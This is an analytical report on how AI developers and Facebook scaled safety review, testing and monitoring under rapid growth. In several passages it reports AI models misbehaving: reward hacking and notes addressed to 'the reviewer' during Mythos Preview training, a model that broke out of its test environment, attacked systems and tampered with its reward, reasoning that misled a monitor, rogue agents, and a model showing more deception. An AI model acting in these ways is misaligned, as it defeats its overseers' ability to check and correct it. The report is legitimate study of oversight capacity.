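A developer could use leading indicators to decide when to hire and lagging indicators to decide when to restrict a product. Hiring takes months, so it has to start from a forecast, and hiring too early wastes little money while use keeps growing. A restriction takes effect at once, so the developer can wait for firmer evidence. Restricting a product because of a mistaken forecast loses sales and makes managers less willing to act on the next warning, whereas they would find recorded harm harder to dismiss.

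But a trigger based on recorded harm is met only after people have been hurt. Waiting for twenty incidents may be tolerable if they are rude answers, but not if they are instructions for a weapon. Harm can also go unrecorded for months, as the breaches at Anthropic show. Hopkins warns that once an indicator has consequences, people have an incentive to manage the indicator instead of the danger. If every recorded incident brings a restriction closer, employees have a reason to classify incidents as minor or to stop looking for them.

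Failures that a developer finds by testing its own safeguards are a better basis for most restrictions than incident counts. In a hypothetical example, a developer plants 100 known violations in its logs each month, and its monitors normally catch 95. A threshold of 11 misses would trigger a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the catch rate fell to 80%, the alarm would go off in 99% of months, and it could do so before the weakness hurt anyone. An incident count with a similar false alarm rate took nearly two and a half months on average to detect a doubling.

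Planted cases are limited because they resemble failures that someone has already imagined. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled might still have caught all 100 planted cases. The monitoring team could also make the cases too easy, so people outside the team should write them and change them often.

Using separate triggers for hiring and restrictions is sound if the developer doesn't base restrictions on incident counts alone. Forecast load would trigger hiring. The developer would stop taking new customers for the product if there were too many missed test cases or if flags were older than a set limit. A single severe incident would suspend the activity that caused it until someone had investigated, since waiting for a second one to establish a rate could take years. As HSE advises for tolerances, senior managers should set these limits, not the head of the team being measured.

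The developer would still have an incentive to overlook incidents, but could weaken it by responding more leniently to incidents it finds itself than to those outsiders find. An incident that staff found and reported within a week might lead to a short pause, while one that a customer or another company reported first would lead to a longer pause and an outside review of the monitoring.

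## How safety testing capacity has held up under rapid growth

Developers could adopt the triggers and release gates described so far. Few records exist of what companies have actually done when growth exceeded what their safety staff could handle, and most come from the companies themselves.

### Facebook's second 10,000

Facebook's 2017 promise to double its safety staff is the closest large-scale precedent. On 31 October, Colin Stretch, the company's general counsel, told a US Senate hearing that Facebook would increase the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. The senators were investigating Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Facebook had admitted that ads and stories posted by Russian operators reached as many as 126 million US users, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Facebook to Throw 10,000 More Workers at Security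 Issues* (2017).

Facebook's user base wasn't growing especially fast. AdExchanger reported 2.07 billion monthly users, 16% more than a year earlier, a rate at which the total would take almost five years to double. If Facebook had hired in proportion to users, it would have added about 1,600 people in a year instead of 10,000. It needed more because people had found new ways to misuse the product. CIO Dive noted that the company had already announced 3,000 more moderators after users broadcast violence in live videos. In 2018 its chief product officer, Chris Cox, conceded that Facebook had been "too slow to anticipate and build teams and tools" for each form of misuse, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Facebook renews promise to lawmakers*.

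Facebook met its target early, doubling its safety and security staff in about ten months. In September 2018 Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, told senators in her *Opening Statement to Congress* that over 20,000 people now worked on safety and security, and that the company could review reports in 50 languages, 24 hours a day. Facebook went from one safety worker for every 207,000 monthly users to about one for every 110,000. An AI developer that hired at this pace could keep up with a workload that doubled every 14 months, like ChatGPT's user base. If the workload doubled every 3.2 months, it would grow almost ninefold in the same ten months.

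Contractors helped Facebook reach the total. The promise covered 20,000 people "including contract workers", according to The Independent, and AdExchanger noted that contractors already made up part of the first 10,000. Facebook's finance chief said some of the additional 10,000 might not be employees either (VentureBeat, 2017). The total therefore doesn't show how many people Facebook itself hired. An AI developer could also use contractors to review ordinary flagged chats, but it would find it harder to use them for work that requires scarce expertise or access to an unreleased model.

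Much less is known about whether the extra people reduced harm. Sandberg said that of the violent content Facebook removed or labelled in the first three months of 2018, its technology had identified over 85% before anyone reported it. IT World Canada (2018) reported this as over 85% of violent content, a much stronger claim. If Facebook acted on 100 violent posts and its software had found 85 of them before users reported them, the share would be 85% whether Facebook had missed ten others or 10,000.

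The figure also reflects software, which Facebook (now Meta) was improving while it hired. On a November 2017 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was at least doubling its security engineering in many places and building new AI to detect bad content (Meta, 2017). The added reviewers' contribution therefore can't be determined from the totals.

Facebook's commitment outlasted the hearings. By September 2021, the company reported that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested over $13 billion (Isenberg, 2021, *Facebook Says It Invested $13 Billion to Address Safety, Security, Misinformation*). The second doubling of staff took three years. Zuckerberg had warned that the spending would significantly reduce profitability, but Facebook could afford it because its revenue was growing by 47% a year when he made the promise.

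### Less time for tests

AI developers have released models more often, which leaves less time to test each one. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which calls for automated evaluations. Automation could justify a shorter schedule, as Anthropic's faster jailbreak searches suggest. But whether OpenAI's testing got worse depends on which tests it dropped and which it only sped up, and a general framework doesn't include that information.

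Obsolete also quoted a former employee who said information about safety procedures was so siloed inside OpenAI that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If other staff were in the same position, they could not have noticed when a team ran out of time for a promised test.

In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited how many requests they could send.

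Suppose four organisations equally share a connection that accepts 60 requests a minute. Running around the clock, each could collect about 454,000 responses in three weeks, but only 108,000 in five days. If an organisation found no failures, the rule of three would let it rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 1 in 150,000 after three weeks, or 1 in 36,000 after five days. Agents are much harder to test under such a limit. If one run takes 200 requests, five days allow only 540 runs, and a tester who found no failures could rule out only rates above 1 in 180.

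To improve these numbers, the developer would have to raise the request limit or allow more days for testing; hiring more testers would not help. It could raise the limit immediately if it had spare computing power.

Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a more difficult version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. According to Canal, one leading developer dismissed the problem and said its model could find new flaws on its own on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it could expose real systems to the model being tested.

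Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributes most of these limits to developers giving access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". That also gives testers a reason to speak anonymously, and anonymity makes their accounts hard to check. The testers have an interest in longer access, and Axios didn't report how many of them had lost time, so their complaints show that some tests were rushed but not that most were.

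### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail how reviewers fell behind. Reviewing capacity ran short in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks in software environments that score its attempts. If an environment is faulty, the model may be able to earn a high score by cheating, which developers call reward hacking.

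In February, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also added many caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

By then Anthropic had automated much of the checking. Software reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to judge the ones it flagged. In spring the company was creating environments faster than this system could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company also discovered that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

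In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software behind them, set a specification that every environment had to meet, and required each repaired environment to pass review again before returning to training. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

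A freeze lets reviewers catch up, but has no lasting effect on the balance between incoming work and capacity. Suppose 120 flagged environments arrive each week and reviewers can clear 100. After ten weeks the backlog is 200. If new work stops, they clear it in two weeks, but ten weeks after the freeze ends, the backlog is 200 again. For lasting relief, the company has to reduce the number of faults, speed up reviews or add reviewers. Anthropic's new specification could reduce the number of faults, but its re-certification rule adds work because someone has to check every repaired environment again.

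Some of the failures occurred in human review. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed the software's correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It didn't say whether the reviewers were short of time, but stricter criteria will probably make reviews take longer. If the average review went from ten minutes to fifteen, the same team would review a third fewer flags in the same time.

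Anthropic also tested what might happen without this kind of quality control. It trained a model on 80 real environments that its models had exploited or that its reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model from before this training and several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a review backlog does in an ordinary training run, where faulty environments are mixed with many sound ones.

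### 150 engineers, then a pause

Anthropic faced a second shortage at about the same time. In early April its security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were running far more autonomous agents, and new computing infrastructure was arriving quickly. The company concluded that "security had to scale with the environment rather than operate at a fixed capacity."

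It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

The reassignment began almost four months before Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* makes it look like a response to them, because it describes the reassignment in the present tense alongside the summer's pauses. Anthropic acted on its forecast of a growing risk, as a staged plan would require, although it hasn't described a threshold set in advance.

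The 150 engineers outnumbered the 119 safety staff that the outside count had found at Anthropic in March. The company could evidently call on many extra people when it chose to. But temporarily reassigned engineers are better suited to a repair that can be finished, such as closing off unused accounts, than to reviewing flags, which keep arriving after the engineers return to their products.

Anthropic had this extra capacity but says it neglected evaluations in its containment and monitoring work, especially those run by outside partners, where the breaches took place. Staff watched some high-risk evaluations live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company had also been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

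After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built software to block escape attempts. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review. The shortage of reviewers was now delaying training instead of letting it continue unchecked, as it had before the pause.

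### OpenAI reorganises its safety teams

On 10 July 2026, Wired published parts of a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly as a result. He said this had created bigger coordination challenges around safety than ever before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment, in a new post covering both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

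The pressure Chen described came from development rather than customers, and has probably grown since. In September OpenAI said its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, according to Fortune (2026). If that speeds up training and releases, there will be more to test.

Chen defended the merger as a way to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. That would address a weakness, since many of the red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed could start only after engineers had built the product. The risk is that the same executive is now responsible for research progress and for the safety work that may have to delay it. The reorganisation also adds no testing hours unless it brings in more staff or removes duplicated work.

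In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, with a spokesperson telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that neither side disputes that the work was divided among senior staff by subject, and that nobody appears to have lost a job over it.

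Dividing a team can reduce its capacity even if everyone stays. Under the square-root staffing rule, one group with enough work for 12 people needs about 15 or 16 to absorb busy periods. Three separate groups, each with enough work for four, need six people each, or 18 in all. Division causes this loss only if the people could have covered for one another. A biologist can't judge most hacking attempts, so specialists in a single Preparedness team might have handled separate queues of work anyway.

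Several OpenAI leaders left within weeks of each other, including Heidecke; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* noted that Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team earlier in the year.

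Executives in sales and operations left in the same period, and one of Axios' sources described the wider departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. So the exits alone don't show that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Losing leaders also directly reduces testing by only a few hours. Their absence matters more when teams compete for resources, as the Superalignment team found after Ilya Sutskever left.

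### Where OpenAI's computing power went

OpenAI relieved some of the pressure by restricting its own work. After preliminary evidence of Astra's hacking abilities emerged on 7 August, it required the model to run in more secure environments. OpenAI said a significant number of workloads remained paused until staff moved them, and that it was giving priority to safety and alignment work.

In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These percentages have different bases, so they don't cancel out in any simple way. If Astra-class models had been using a share s of the total, the overall change was

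change in total = 0.172 × (1 − s) − 0.592 × s

OpenAI's total use of processors stayed the same only if Astra's share had been about 23%. If the share was larger, total use fell, and if it was smaller, total use rose. Either way, OpenAI could do more with its other models while its most capable one was paused, and that work needs testing too.

Sam Altman told TIME that the slowdown had also moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View. He didn't quantify either, so outsiders can't compare the added capacity with the added work, which was considerable. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that OpenAI had notified over 100 institutions about rogue agents by early October. Investigating such cases is likely to occupy some of the experts who would otherwise test the next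 model.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He argued that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson believes this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures are growing as models become more capable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

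A former OpenAI employee wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Enlarging the safety team does not by itself create that redundancy. If every reviewer relies on the same monitor, doubling the number of reviewers will not reveal what the monitor misses.

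How much a second check helps depends on how a company connects it to the first. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer would each recognise 90% of real problems, and their mistakes are independent. If both examine everything and either can stop the activity, only the 1% of problems that both miss will escape. But if the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags and can dismiss it, both have to recognise a problem to stop it, so they catch 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and miss 19%. Adding a reviewer in this way reduces false alarms but catches fewer real problems than the monitor alone. The flags that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed are an example of this loss.

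A second reviewer could re-examine every dismissed flag. In the same example, the system would then catch 89% of real problems, close to the monitor's limit. This takes much more staff time because most flags are usually false alarms. If nine out of ten flags are false alarms, the second reviewer has to look at about 91% of all flags, which nearly doubles review hours.

Robinson knew OpenAI's launches well, and Anthropic's admission that it had relied on a single layer suggests that the weakness he describes wasn't confined to OpenAI. Still, his judgement is one person's view, not a measurement of testing capacity. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. A spokesperson said the company would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian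 Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

OpenAI has stopped a launch because of safety test results at least once since the summer. On 28 September it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in alignment tests and showed more deception. OpenAI thus gave the tests enough time and weight to stop a major launch. Robinson could reply that there may still be too little redundancy, since a plant can shut down safely once and still lack a backup for the next failure.

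Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and there is no reported link to Robinson's resignation.

### Safety without a department

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk later defended having no separate safety department there.

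There is a reasonable case for spreading safety work across a company. Engineers responsible for the safety of what they build can correct a fault before it reaches a tester, and can't assume another department will catch it. Chen used a similar argument to defend the merger at OpenAI, as did Anthropic when it objected to the outside count of its safety staff.

Those two companies nevertheless have people whose main job is safety, and some of the work is hard to do without them. Someone has to clear flags on launch day, when product engineers are busiest, and engineers are a poor choice to red-team their own features. A company with no safety department may still do this work, but it would need to record the hours spent on it to know whether it was doing enough. Outsiders would find this even harder to judge, because there would be no safety team whose size they could track.

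### People, automation or a pause

The table compares the cases in which a company reported a response.

| Case | What grew | What fell behind | What prompted the response | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017–18 | forms of misuse | content and ad review | public harm and a Senate inquiry | doubled staff, partly with contractors; improved detection software |
| Anthropic's training, spring 2026 | new training environments | vetting and repair | faults found by its own checks | froze changes for a month; rebuilt automated and human review |
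| Anthropic's security, spring 2026 | internal agents, infrastructure, model capability | defences and monitoring | a forecast by its security team | moved about 150 engineers; paused most new features |
| Anthropic, after July 2026 | danger from cybersecurity tests | isolation and live monitoring | breaches of real systems | paused tests and some training; automated blocking |
| OpenAI's reorganisation, July 2026 | pace of training and releases | coordination | a management decision | merged safety and research under one leader |
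| OpenAI, August 2026 | model capability | security and monitoring | the Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | paused training; moved compute and researchers |

None of the five responses by AI companies relied mainly on new hiring. The companies reassigned existing staff, automated part of the work or stopped the activity that created it. This is consistent with how long hiring takes, but it could also reflect what companies choose to announce, since a pause is more newsworthy than steady recruitment.

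Five cases would be too few to support a general rule even if they were a random sample. If hiring were the main relief in 45% of such episodes, a random sample of five would include no episode of that kind about 5% of the time. These five also aren't random, because they all come from two companies that noticed a problem and then either disclosed it or had staff who talked to reporters. The table would leave out a developer whose backlog grew unnoticed, or one that hired early enough to avoid a shortage.

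Companies' own explanations of what worked need particular caution. Anthropic suspects that investing heavily in quality control may have prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in the same work contributed to those that occurred. Both could be true, but this reasoning would fit almost any number of incidents. It would be more informative if Anthropic published comparable counts from before and after the freeze. For March and September, these could show how many new environments its teams submitted, how many its monitors flagged, how long each one waited for a reviewer, and how many dismissals a second reviewer overturned.
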